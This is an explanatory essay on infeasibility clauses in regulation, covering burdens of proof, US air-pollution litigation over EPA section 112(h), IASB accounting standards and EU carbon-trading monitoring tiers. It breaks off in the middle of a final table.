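# Who must prove that a safety measurement method is infeasible

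## What an infeasibility clause is and what it means to prove one

Safety rules often specify how a company must measure a risk, such as with a particular instrument, a laboratory test, or a trial of a set length. Regulators do this because they want the best measurement they can get, and because figures from different companies are hard to compare if each company measures in its own way. But no method suits every site and every product. Regulators receive similar letters from companies that cannot supply the required measurement and from companies that could but would rather not, because the test is expensive or because they suspect the result will be unfavorable.

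Many rules contain an infeasibility clause, which lets a party replace a required assessment method once someone has shown that the method is unworkable. The required method is the preferred method, and its replacement is the fallback method. Suppose a regulator of ski lifts requires every operator to scan the main steel cable once a year with a magnetic instrument that detects broken wires deep inside it, but allows operators to inspect the cable by eye where scanning is infeasible. Scanning is the preferred method, inspection by eye is the fallback method, and the exception is the infeasibility clause. Inspection by eye finds broken wires on the surface but not inside, so whenever an operator uses the clause, the regulator learns less about the cable's condition.

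Environmental, drug and financial regulators have worked with infeasibility clauses for decades. AI developers already drop or replace tests they call unworkable, and few rules settle who must prove that claim.

Exceptions are fairly easy to justify in principle. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that general rules sometimes fit a situation badly and that unforeseen events can make compliance impossible. It also warned that an agency that excuses some parties and not others may look biased, or be biased. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as proof and who must supply it.

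### The two burdens

Lawyers long used "burden of proof" to mean two things. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished them in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a judge to consider a claim. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the judge undecided.

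Suppose a lift operator claims that the scanner will not fit in the cramped lower station of an old lift. If the operator bears the burden of production and offers no evidence, the claim fails immediately. Now suppose the operator sends drawings and an engineer's statement, and the regulator's engineer responds with photographs of a scanner working in a similar station elsewhere. If a hearing officer finds the two sides equally convincing, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. If the operator bears it, the operator loses and must scan the cable; if the regulator bears it, the operator wins and an inspector inspects the cable by lamp instead.

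This happened in the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, rejected the schooling a Maryland county offered him and sought the cost of a private school. An administrative law judge called the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the county. A federal court then moved the burden to the county. The judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief, and they lost.

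O'Connor, who also wrote that opinion, remarked that very few cases end in a true tie. This is a good reason not to overstate the importance of the burden of persuasion where evidence is plentiful. Ties are probably more common where a measurement method is new and few people have tried it.

In American administrative law, the default rule is that the party seeking a rule or order loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Greenwich Collieries*, which involved a coal miner, Andrew Ondecko, who had claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. The Department of Labor applied its "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won when the evidence balanced. The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise,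 and the majority concluded that Congress had meant the burden of persuasion. The majority also objected that the department's reading would let each agency choose who loses a tie.

The "proponent" is not obvious when a party pleads infeasibility. An operator who must apply for permission to drop the scan is clearly asking for an order, but one who stops scanning and waits for the regulator to seek a penalty is not. American courts have mostly resolved this by requiring whoever relies on an exemption to establish it. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), a naval contractor had laid off 31 people, 30 of them aged 40 or over, and relied on a statutory exemption for decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age". The U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer had to produce evidence for the exemption and also persuade the factfinder that it applied. A legislature can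 choose differently, but an infeasibility clause written as an ordinary exemption will tend to leave the operator with both burdens.

A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how sure the judge must be. The usual standard in American civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt", is higher still. The choice of standard can decide a case. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor claimed that its sales representatives were exempt from overtime pay, and lost at trial because its proof was not clear and convincing. The justices unanimously held that a preponderance was enough and sent the case back. They did not accept the employees' argument that the standard should be higher because the employer controlled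 much of the evidence, so an American legislature that wants stricter proof of infeasibility should write that standard into the statute.

### Five things that people call infeasible

Parties use the word "infeasible" for at least five different complaints, and different evidence would settle each of them.

| The complaint | An example from ski lifts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible | No scanner fits in the station | Dimensions of the station and of the scanners on sale |
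| Too costly | A scanner fits only if the operator rebuilds the station | Builders' quotes, set against the value of knowing about the inner wires |
| Unethical | Only a real cable failure with people aboard would show how passengers fare | A moral judgement about the test |
| Too slow for the decision | A fatigue test takes two years and the season opens in two months | The length of the test, the date of the decision and the date the operator could have started |
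| Not yet tried | Nobody has attempted to scan a lift of this type | An attempt |

Technical infeasibility means that nobody can carry out the method with the techniques and equipment available. Unreasonable cost means that someone could carry it out, but it would cost more than the better information is worth. People often confuse the two, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting rules for companies in many countries, once had to choose between them. One of its standards requires a company that changes an accounting policy to rework its earlier figures as if it had always followed the new policy. An older version excused companies when this was "impracticable". In 2002 the board proposed to excuse them instead when the work would cause "undue cost or effort".

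The IASB dropped the idea after receiving more than 160 comment letters on the wider package of changes. It gave two reasons, which accompany *IAS 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors* (2003). The first was that a test based on each management's view of undue cost would be too subjective for different companies to apply consistently. The second was that weighing costs against benefits was the board's job when it set the requirement, not the job of companies when they applied it. The second reason carries over well to safety rules. Whether a scan is worth the price of a new station is a question about how much the public should pay for safety, and the operator has no special standing to answer it. The board has not been perfectly consistent, though. Its 2006 standard on how companies report their business segments excuses them from some requirements where the information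 is not available and would cost too much to develop.

The parties may agree on every fact about a test and still disagree about whether it is unethical, so an engineer is poorly suited to settle that question. Whether there is too little time to run a test depends on the schedule, and the party making that complaint may have caused the problem by starting late.

"Not yet tried" concerns what anybody knows about the method, whereas the other four concern what the method requires, what it costs, what it does to people or how long it takes. The party claiming "not yet tried" can usually change what is known by trying the method. If a judge accepts the claim, a party that makes no attempt ends up better off than one that tries and succeeds. The claim also makes the burden of persuasion decide the whole case instead of only close ones, because when neither side has data, whoever bears the burden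 loses.

Under the current accounting standard, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, a requirement is impracticable only when the company "cannot apply it after making every reasonable effort to do so". A company therefore can't claim impracticability without first making that effort. If the attempt itself would be ruinous or dangerous, the party's objection is about cost or ethics, and it should have to support that objection with evidence of the cost or harm.

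The same standard also covers another kind of departure, where a company believes that following a rule would make its accounts misleading. If other companies in similar circumstances follow the rule, the IASB presumes that following it would not mislead, and the company has to rebut that presumption. A lift regulator could apply the same approach to infeasibility. If an operator claimed that it couldn't scan a lift, but a neighbour scanned the same model every spring, the regulator would presume that scanning was feasible and the operator would have to show otherwise.

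### Five questions about any clause

Infeasibility clauses in quite different fields can be compared by putting the same five questions to each.

1. What triggers the exception? The clause may cover only technical infeasibility or also cost, ethics and time, and it may or may not demand an attempt first.
2. Who proves it? A full answer assigns both burdens and sets the standard of proof.
3. Who judges the claim? It may be the regulator, a court or an outside expert. Under self-certification, the regulated party judges its own claim.
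4. What follows if the claim succeeds? The party may move to a weaker measurement, or to a fixed treatment such as a conservative default, which treats an unmeasured risk as high until measurement shows otherwise. A lift under a conservative default might run half empty until somebody scanned its cable.
5. When does the exception end? It may expire on a date, or carry a duty to return, which is the obligation to go back to the preferred method once that becomes feasible. Some exceptions have neither.

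ACUS urged American agencies to set standards and procedures for waivers, treat similar parties alike, announce how long each waiver lasts and publish written reasons. It also said that an agency that keeps granting similar waivers should consider rewriting the rule. Its first recommendation refers to applicants "demonstrating" that their conduct will achieve the rule's purpose, but none of the nine recommendations specifies which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

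The answers affect one another. If the fallback is a half-empty lift, an operator has little reason to falsely claim that a station is cramped, and the regulator can accept weaker proof. If the fallback is an easy look with a lamp, the proof requirement is almost the only safeguard against a false claim.

### Where to put the burden

The usual argument for burdening the regulated party is that it holds the information. The operator has the drawings and the keys to the station. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, turned this into a small economic model. (By "burden of proof" they mean what lawyers call the burden of production.) In their model, the party with the burden presents evidence only when the evidence is on its side, and the other party presents nothing. A burden on the operator therefore costs money only when scanning really is infeasible, and a burden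 on the regulator only when it is feasible. To keep the expense of disputes down, a court should burden the operator when

p × C(operator) < (1 − p) × C(regulator)

where p is the chance that the claim of infeasibility is true and each C is that side's cost of proving its position. Say that one claim in ten is true, that an operator spends $5,000 to prove a true claim and that the regulator spends $20,000 to refute a false one. Burdening the operator then costs $500 per claim on average, against $18,000 for burdening the regulator. If proof costs the operator $200,000, the first figure rises to $20,000 and the regulator becomes the cheaper choice, though only just.

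The model leaves out much that matters for safety. Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence shows, which is rarely true of an operator and a distant regulator. They also count only the expense of the dispute, not the harm from a wrong answer, such as a lift running for years on a cable that nobody has looked inside. Counting that harm would usually strengthen the case for putting the burden of proof on the operator, because a mistaken exception can kill people, which is worse than the money lost to a mistaken refusal.

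In law, too, having better information does not settle which side bears the burden of proof. The Schaffers' lawyers argued that the school should bear it because it knew more. The U.S. Supreme Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it, because Congress had already given parents the right to see the school's records and, if they disagreed with its evaluation, to obtain an independent one at public expense. By the same reasoning, a regulator with the power to enter the station and bring its own scanner has less need for the burden to fall on the other side, though it still needs the staff and money to use that power.

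Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the operator is that it earns money from ticket sales while passengers carry the risk, and it is the one asking for special treatment. This seems right but incomplete, since passengers also benefit from a running lift.

However, an operator that bears the burden has to prove a negative. Strictly speaking, it must rule out every scanner there is, including some it has never heard of, while the regulator needs to find only one that fits. Much of this difficulty comes from loose drafting, and a clause limited to equipment on sale on a given date, or to every reasonable effort, gives the operator something it can prove. Better drafting doesn't remove all of the difficulty or expense. In *Meacham* the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that a burden of persuasion makes an exemption "harder and costlier" to defend than a burden of production alone. In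 *Schaffer* it noted that a single hearing cost schools about $8,000 to $12,000, money that might have gone to teaching. An operator could similarly argue that the money it spends proving infeasibility might have gone to cable maintenance.

The expense falls hardest on small firms, because a consultant's report costs a village hill with one lift about as much as it costs a large resort. Accounting rule-makers addressed this with a simplified standard for small companies. It keeps the "undue cost or effort" relief that they rejected for the full standard, and a company that uses the relief must disclose how and why, according to the accounting site IAS Plus. The IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, says the relief is available only in specified situations, such as finding the fair value of an investment property.

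A legislature can also split the burdens, so that the operator must produce evidence that the method is infeasible and the regulator must then persuade the decision-maker that it is feasible. The employer in *Meacham* wanted roughly this arrangement. A split prevents an operator from relying on a one-sentence letter, and it spares a small operator the expense of winning a contest between experts. It works badly for a method that nobody has tried, because the operator need only file something plausible and the regulator has no data to rebut it.

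## Unmeasurable emissions in US air pollution law

In US air pollution law, the party claiming that measurement is infeasible is often the regulator. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set numerical limits on toxic emissions, but section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act lets the agency write a different kind of rule, such as an instruction to maintain a furnace, when measuring the emissions is not practicable. Companies have little reason to object, since such an instruction is usually easier to satisfy than a numerical limit. Environmental groups do object, and the outcomes of several of their lawsuits have depended on how much the EPA must show before it can use section 112(h).

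### How section 112(h) works

From 1970 to 1990, EPA had to set limits for hazardous air pollutants based on the risk each one posed to health. In that time it listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven, according to *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air pollution rules. In 1990 Congress gave up on this approach, wrote its own list of nearly 200 pollutants and told EPA to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieve.

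For existing plants in a category of 30 or more, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. In a smaller category, EPA averages the best five. EPA ignores cost when setting this minimum but considers it when deciding whether to require more. These rules apply in full to "major" sources. The U.S. Code's *Hazardous air pollutants* (2008) defines a major source as a site that emits, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons a year of several combined.

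EPA sets and enforces these limits using stack tests, in which engineers usually sample a plant's exhaust three times. It ranks plants by the results, calculates each limit from the cleanest ones, and uses further tests to find out which plants exceed it. If nobody can measure an emission, EPA can neither calculate a limit for it nor enforce one.

Under section 112(h), if EPA's Administrator judges that it is "not feasible" to set or enforce a numerical limit, the agency may require equipment, a design or a work practice instead. A work practice is a required procedure, such as tuning a burner every year. Congress confined "not feasible" to two situations. In the first, the plant can't send the pollutant through a stack or duct built to emit or capture it, as with dust blowing off an open heap, or a law forbids it from doing so. In the second, measuring emissions from a "particular class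 of sources" is "not practicable due to technological and economic limitations".

The replacement must still be "consistent with" the Act's requirement of the greatest achievable reduction. Under section 112(h)(3), a plant owner can propose another way of cutting emissions, and EPA must allow it if the owner establishes, after public notice and comment, that it cuts emissions at least as much as the prescribed practice. Section 112(h)(4) requires EPA to return to a numerical limit whenever it is feasible to set and enforce one. Congress set no deadline for this and did not assign anyone to check whether instruments have improved. In practice, the question comes up when EPA carries out the periodic reviews that the Act requires, or when somebody sues.

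Congress didn't extend the clause to all sources. EPA can choose management practices for most smaller sources without considering feasibility. Waste incinerators fall under a neighbouring section, which gives EPA no power to substitute work practices for emission limits. Small coal-fired boilers are an exception among the smaller sources because the strict regime covers some of their pollutants. EPA (2013) therefore had to invoke section 112(h) to prescribe tune-ups instead of limits on their mercury and polycyclic organic matter.

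Under section 112(h), EPA has to find that measurement is impracticable and point to support for that finding in the rulemaking record. This works much like a burden of production at trial, although the section mentions neither that burden nor the other trial burden, persuasion. Anyone who challenges the rule must then convince the judges that EPA acted arbitrarily or violated the statute. Judges give weight to the agency's technical judgement, so EPA tends to win close engineering questions, but it has done worse when it did not make the finding.

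### The kilns that nobody had measured

When the D.C. Circuit decided *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2007, more than 500 brick kilns and more than 50 ceramics kilns were operating in the United States. Together they emitted over 6,440 tons of hazardous pollutants a year, including hydrofluoric and hydrochloric acid and particles containing arsenic and lead.

In 2002 EPA proposed limits based on the pollution controls of the best-performing kilns. Manufacturers replied that installing those controls would be technologically and economically infeasible, because some kilns had no sewer to take the wastewater from a wet scrubber and other devices would have interfered with production. These objections concerned reducing emissions, whereas section 112(h)(2)(B) covers only measuring them. EPA still accepted the objections and based its limit for existing large brick kilns on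 a weaker device. The judges struck that limit down because the statutory minimum reflects what the best plants achieve, whether or not every plant can match them.

EPA set no emission limit for existing ceramics kilns or for some types of new ones. Citing section 112(h), it instead required them to burn clean fuels. It reasoned that these kilns had no control devices and could not practically switch to cleaner clay, and that it had no data from which to calculate what clean fuels achieved. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because EPA had determined only that it lacked data from ceramics kilns, not that measuring their emissions was impracticable. The court added that the kilns already burned clean fuels, so the rule would have had no effect on emissions.

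Measurement is impracticable when someone who runs the test can't get a usable result, or could get one only at an unreasonable price. Data are missing when nobody has run the test, and EPA can fix that by ordering plants to test. The lack of a test therefore doesn't make measurement impracticable under section 112(h). If it did, the kiln owners would have an incentive to help the agency avoid testing.

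The judges were less careful about cost. Congress wrote "technological and economic limitations", so on a literal reading, a test that works is not impracticable just because it is expensive. The 2007 opinion paraphrased this as "technologically or economically impracticable". In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), a ruling on industrial boilers, the judges misquoted the statute, with "or" in place of "and". Neither case depended on the difference, but a future case could if someone claims that a test costs too much.

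Judge Williams, who joined the 2007 decision, suggested another way to help plants with real difficulties. EPA may divide a category into subcategories, so that a kiln with unusual constraints is compared only with similar kilns. The kiln would still face a numerical limit, and EPA would not have to pretend that its emissions could not be measured.

### What happened when EPA collected the data

The court's strictness led to a long delay. The judges threw out the whole kiln rule in 2007, and EPA did not publish a replacement until October 2015, after the Sierra Club had sued again to force it to act. *Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), the D.C. Circuit's decision in the second round of litigation, describes how EPA spent years gathering measurements. To answer one request for information, the manufacturer Kohler switched a decommissioned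 scrubber back on at a kiln in South Carolina, and EPA used the results to help set a limit. The new rule contained emission limits for makers of floor tile, wall tile and sanitaryware. For the pollutants those limits covered, at least, EPA had lacked measurements in 2003 because it had not made enough effort to get them.

Many of the new limits rested on very few tests. EPA dealt with this by using a statistical tool, the upper prediction limit, which estimates a level that the best plants should stay under in a future test. For results that follow a normal distribution, the calculation is

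limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

where n is the number of results in hand, s is their standard deviation, m is the number of runs averaged in a later compliance test, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. Suppose the best kilns average 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, and a compliance test has three runs. At 99 percent confidence, 30 results give a limit of about 13, while three results give about 21. Scarce data therefore leads to a looser limit, so companies still gain something from scarcity, but they don't escape the limit altogether.

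The D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's use of the method on as few as three data points. It objected only to five limits that EPA had adjusted by hand without adequate explanation. Brick manufacturers asked EPA to discard some surprisingly low readings from kilns with simple controls. EPA checked the readings and asked the manufacturers for more evidence, but they offered mostly speculation, and the court denied the industry's challenges.

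Missing data did cause a problem in another part of the 2015 rule. The Act lets EPA set a health-based limit, instead of one based on the best performers, for a pollutant with an "established" health threshold. EPA used this option for hydrogen chloride, hydrogen fluoride and chlorine, which required it to conclude that none of them posed a cancer risk. It had found no scientific body that classed them as carcinogens, and argued that it did not have to prove a negative.

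The judges agreed that EPA did not need proof beyond all doubt. But they distinguished studies that look for cancer and don't find it, which are some reason to think a chemical safe, from an absence of significant studies, which is mainly what EPA had relied on. EPA had itself noted that there was little research on whether hydrogen chloride causes cancer. The judges sent the rule back. No one invoked section 112(h) on this point, but the mistake resembles the one in 2007, when EPA also treated a lack of knowledge as a finding.

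Congress handled the same problem more cautiously in the procedure for removing a pollutant from its list. Under the U.S. Code, a petitioner must show that there is "adequate data" to determine that the substance may not reasonably be anticipated to cause harm, so a substance that nobody has studied stays on the list.

### Readings too faint to trust

Industrial boilers were a harder problem than kilns because EPA had test results for them, but many of those results provided almost no information. Its rule covered an estimated 14,136 existing boilers and process heaters at 1,700 sites, according to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources* (2013). In March 2011 the agency set numerical limits on their emissions of dioxins and furans, two families of toxic compounds that can form during combustion, but by December it wanted to withdraw those limits.

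The reason was the detection limit, the smallest amount that a test can reliably tell apart from zero. A reading has to be some way above that limit before it is accurate enough to use as a number. *EPA Releases Industrial Boiler MACT Reconsideration Rule* (2011), from the law firm newsletter Troutman Energy Report, summarised EPA's position that 55 percent of its dioxin and furan data fell below the detection limit and almost all of it fell below the level of reliable accuracy. EPA proposed a periodic tune-up instead. As EPA described it, a technician inspects the burner and the flame, checks the system that mixes air and fuel, and measures carbon monoxide before and after making adjustments. The tune-up is meant to reduce dioxin by making the boiler burn its fuel well.

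NACAA (2012), the association of state and local regulators, objected that a result below the detection limit neither makes testing impracticable nor puts a plant in violation. NACAA added that if EPA thought emissions from some boilers were insignificant, it should say so and use the powers it had for such cases. In its final rule, EPA kept the tune-up for every subcategory of boiler.

EPA had a better case here than it had with the ceramics kilns, because people had run the tests and the agency could point to what went wrong. An average of the best performers' readings would have been mostly noise. NACAA still had a point, because even a faint reading gives an upper bound on what a boiler emits. EPA could have set a limit at the lowest level that tests measure reliably, which would have caught any boiler that was far dirtier than the rest. A tune-up produces a carbon monoxide reading but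 no dioxin reading, so the rule does little to generate the evidence that would trigger the duty to revisit the question. EPA's finding applied only to this class of source, not to dioxin in general, since the 2015 kiln rule included a dioxin standard for tile makers.

Another of EPA's claims about boilers looks weaker. The agency wrote that scheduling stack tests for backup boilers was "technically infeasible" because they run rarely and unpredictably. But an owner could presumably start one for a test. That would take fuel and staff time, so the objection is about cost rather than technical feasibility.

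EPA had more trouble with faint readings when it used them to loosen a limit. Many organic pollutants are hard to measure individually, so EPA limited carbon monoxide as a stand-in for them, on the theory that incomplete burning produces both. It tested this by comparing carbon monoxide with formaldehyde in paired tests. The two fell together until carbon monoxide reached about 300 parts per million. Below 150 parts per million, average formaldehyde appeared to rise again.

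EPA knew of no chemical reason for that rise and suspected that measurements were imprecise at very low concentrations. It concluded that the readings were not reliable enough to support a limit. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit had accepted this explanation when the Sierra Club used the same readings to argue against using the stand-in at all. However, EPA also cited the readings as evidence that cutting carbon monoxide below 130 parts per million would bring no further benefit, and it raised every lower limit to 130. For one type of new coal boiler, EPA had calculated a limit of 6 parts per million in 2011.

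In March 2018 the D.C. Circuit found this arbitrary, because EPA could not dismiss the readings as untrustworthy and then rely on them to show that organic pollution had stopped falling. The judges sent the limits back to the agency but left them in force in the meantime, as the Sierra Club had asked, because removing them would have left the pollutants uncontrolled. This remedy seems wiser than the one in 2007, after which a new rule for kilns took eight years.

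### Thin evidence for a real obstacle

The same 2018 ruling upheld EPA on a different point. Standard emission tests are designed for boilers that are running steadily, not heating up or cooling down. EPA found it technically infeasible to test during these periods and set work practices for them. The Sierra Club disputed how long the exception lasted but did not contest the finding in general.

EPA's 2015 version of the rule let startup continue for four hours after a boiler first supplied useful heat. EPA had very little information about industrial boilers, so it used hourly data from boilers that generate electricity, the best 12 percent of which stabilized within four hours. EPA admitted that some industrial boilers could stabilize sooner, and the Sierra Club argued that the agency needed a specific finding before excusing them. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the Act's test is whether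 measurement is practicable for a "particular class of sources", and EPA had no good way to distinguish the boilers that stabilized quickly from the rest.

EPA lost in 2007 for lack of data but won in 2018 with data that it called scant, partly because in 2018 it had first identified a physical obstacle to measuring and needed data only to estimate how long the obstacle lasted. The judges also accepted the thin evidence partly because it was a stopgap. Operators had to record temperatures, pressures and fuel use, write a startup plan that the public could inspect, and be ready to explain why they could not switch on their controls sooner. Those records would help EPA tighten the rule later.

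EPA also gave operators a reason to reveal how quickly their boilers could start, by reducing paperwork for any who chose a shorter startup period. The Sierra Club complained that this let the companies decide what was practicable. The complaint has some force, since an operator with a quick boiler could still take the four hours. But EPA had no other easy way to learn which boilers were quick, and the judges called the approach "creative". An operator who wanted more than the one hour EPA allowed for starting particle controls had to make a case to the permitting authority that the deadline was unsafe.

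The judges stressed that Congress had left feasibility to "the judgment of the Administrator". This wording matters more since 2024, when the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. EPA probably keeps most of its discretion over feasibility, because Congress expressly granted that discretion.

### When a single plant wants a different test

If a plant that faces a numerical limit wants to measure its emissions by a method other than the one EPA specifies, the burden is on the plant. Under 40 CFR 63.7(f), which applies across the hazardous pollutant programme, the owner must notify EPA, justify not using the specified method, and validate the substitute with a procedure called Method 301.

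Method 301 is a field trial of the substitute method. The plant runs the substitute alongside an accepted method, or on samples that contain a known amount of the pollutant, to determine whether its results are biased and how much they scatter. According to the regulatory text reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a method intended for many plants must also have its detection limit established and pass a ruggedness test, which shows whether small changes in how people carry out the method alter the result. Both checks are optional for a method that only one plant will use.

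Until EPA approves the substitute, the plant generally has to keep using the specified method, even if validation of the substitute fails. The regulation appears to let a plant use the substitute if EPA has not answered a complete request within 45 days, but only if the plant has already done the validation. EPA's separate rules for new plants also require prior approval of alternative methods, as the text in J. J. Keller shows. Some of EPA's oil and gas rules are less strict and accept an engineer's certificate of infeasibility.

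Under section 112(h), EPA must support a finding that measurement is impracticable, and may then replace measurement with a tune-up that measures no dioxin. A plant must instead show that its own test works, which it can settle by experiment. Showing that the specified test is difficult does not help its case. The regulator continues to receive results from the specified test while the plant gathers its evidence.

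## Plants that cannot meet the monitoring standard in EU carbon trading

European Union law also puts the burden of proof on a plant that wants to measure its emissions less accurately than the rules require. Unlike the American rules, it contains a formula for deciding when better measurement costs too much. The formula is part of the EU Emissions Trading System, which caps greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, factories, ships and some flights. An operator must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can buy and sell allowances. In August 2026 an allowance cost about €82 to €85, according to the Italian energy site RiEnergia.

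At that price, an owner whose factory emits 200,000 tonnes a year gains more than €160,000 if its meter reads 1 percent low, because it keeps 2,000 allowances that it should have surrendered. An owner who suspects such an error therefore has a good reason not to replace the meter.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), usually called the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation, sets the measurement rules. Every operator writes a monitoring plan that explains how it will determine its emissions, and a national authority has to approve the plan. An operator that can't use the preferred method therefore has to make its case in advance, rather than abandon the method and wait for somebody to object. Each year the operator reports its emissions by 31 March, after an independent verifier has examined the report, and surrenders its allowances by 30 September.

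### How the tiers work

Most plants calculate their carbon dioxide emissions instead of measuring them in the chimney. A gas-fired plant meters its gas, multiplies the quantity by the energy in each unit of gas and by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and corrects for any carbon that does not burn. Only 274 installations, or 3.2 percent, had instruments measuring continuously in the chimney in 2024, according to the European Commission's report *on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025).

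Each number in the calculation has its own tiers of data quality. Higher tiers are more accurate and usually more expensive. For the quantity of fuel or raw material, tier 2 allows 5 percent uncertainty and tier 3 allows 2.5 percent. For the chemistry of the fuel, moving up a tier often means replacing a standard value from a published table with laboratory analyses of what the plant burns.

The regulation defines uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval that covers random scatter and systematic error. If a plant reports 100,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 5 percent, the true figure probably lies between 95,000 and 105,000 tonnes. The operator still surrenders 100,000 allowances, because the obligation is based on the reported figure.

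The required tier depends on the size of the plant and the importance of the fuel or material, which the rules call a source stream. Plants in the two larger size categories must use the highest tier for every major source stream, meaning one that accounts for a substantial part of their emissions. Smaller plants have a lower minimum. For minor streams, any operator may use the best tier that is feasible at reasonable cost, and for trivial ones it may make a cautious estimate. The table shows these categories and the number of plants in each, from the European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a staff paper published with the market report. The last column gives the accuracy that a plant must reach if it abandons the tiers.

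| Category | Average yearly emissions | Share of installations in 2024 | Normal concession for a major stream | Whole-plant limit without tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 tonnes | 71.1% | One or two tiers lower | 7.5% |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | 22.4% | One or two tiers lower | 5.0% |
| C | More than 500,000 tonnes | 6.5% | One tier lower | 2.5% |

An operator that can't reach the required tier moves down one or two tiers before anyone considers dropping the tier system. It can never go below tier 1. If the normal reduction is not enough, the authority can let the operator go lower for an agreed period, provided the operator submits a plan to improve its measurements in that time.

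These concessions are fairly common among the biggest plants. In 2024, 97 category C installations in 18 countries (17.1 percent of the category) fell short of the highest tier for at least one number in the calculation, according to the European Commission. The year before, 98 did.

### What the operator has to show

Article 17 of the regulation covers technical infeasibility and Article 18 covers unreasonable cost. Under both, the operator submits a justification and the national authority assesses it. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025), a non-binding guidance document, describes technical feasibility as the operator's ability to meet a requirement at all. The operator must demonstrate that it lacks the resources to do so within the required time.

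Article 17's test for technical infeasibility is fairly loose. A claim that nobody makes a suitable meter would qualify, but so might a claim that the operator can't install one by January. The article gives no formula for deciding such claims, so the authority has to judge them itself.

The operator bears the burden of production. The regulation does not mention a burden of persuasion, but the guidance permits a lower tier only where the operator demonstrates its case "to the satisfaction of the competent authority". If the authority remains undecided, it is not satisfied, so in practice the operator has to keep the higher tier. Neither article sets a standard of proof.

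### A price for accuracy

Under Article 18, a cost is unreasonable if it exceeds the benefit, and the regulation defines the benefit in euros. For an improvement that makes a measurement more accurate, the cost is unreasonable when

C > P × E × (U(current) − U(required))

where C is the extra cost per year, P is a fixed reference price per allowance, and E is the average yearly emissions, over the last three years, from the fuel or material in question. U(current) is the uncertainty that the operator actually achieves now, and U(required) is the most that the better tier allows. The product of E and the difference in uncertainty is the "improvement factor", expressed in tonnes.

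The Commission raised the reference price from €20 to €80 in 2023. A parallel rule for fuel suppliers, who are joining a separate trading system, uses €60.

For example, a plant might emit 200,000 tonnes a year, all from one fuel, and have a meter with an uncertainty of 5 percent when the required tier allows 2.5 percent. The improvement factor is 200,000 × 0.025, or 5,000 tonnes, and at €80 a tonne the benefit is €400,000 a year. The authority can insist on a better meter unless it would cost more than that a year. The operator must spread the price of equipment over its working life, so a meter that lasts ten years could cost €4 million, ignoring maintenance, before the expense became unreasonable.

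The €400,000 is in effect the value of the additional emissions that the plant could leave unreported with the worse meter. With an uncertainty of 5 percent, it could under-report by 10,000 tonnes and still be within the permitted range, compared with 5,000 tonnes at 2.5 percent. This is a demanding way to value accuracy, because a meter with random errors reads high about as often as it reads low, so the average loss is much smaller. But it suits a system in which the operator may know which way its meter errs and the authority does not.

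A fixed price also prevents operators from timing their claims. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reported in *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) that allowance prices fell by 29 percent over three months in early 2026. If the formula had followed a market price that started at €80, the benefit in the example would have dropped to €284,000 by the end of that period, and the cost of a few borderline meters would have become unreasonable even though nothing about the measurement had changed.

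The regulation sets the improvement factor at 1 percent of emissions for improvements that have no direct effect on a meter's accuracy, such as analysing more fuel samples, calibrating instruments more often or replacing a standard value with laboratory results. For the plant above, that comes to €160,000 a year. The figure is arbitrary but sensible, because an operator that has never analysed its fuel doesn't know how far the standard value is from the truth, and so can't calculate what an analysis would be worth. Without a fixed figure, the operator could argue that nobody had shown any benefit.

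The cost of monitoring improvements always counts as reasonable up to a total of €4,000 a year, whatever the formula gives. For plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year, the threshold is €1,000.

### Where the discretion goes

The IASB rejected a cost test for accounting changes partly because it did not want each company deciding what better figures were worth. The Commission addressed the same objection by setting the value of better figures itself. The reference price and the tier limits are the same for everyone, so an operator can't argue that accuracy matters less at its plant, and an official can't refuse an exception because the operator seems rich. A verifier has also already examined the emissions figures.

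The remaining inputs come from the operator. It estimates the cost of the improvement, proposes how many years the equipment will last and assesses the uncertainty of its present meter. Suppose that the plant in the example needs a metering system that costs €600,000 more than the one it has. The outcome then depends on the other two inputs:

| Present uncertainty | Working life of the new system | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Can the authority insist? |
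|---|---|---|---|---|
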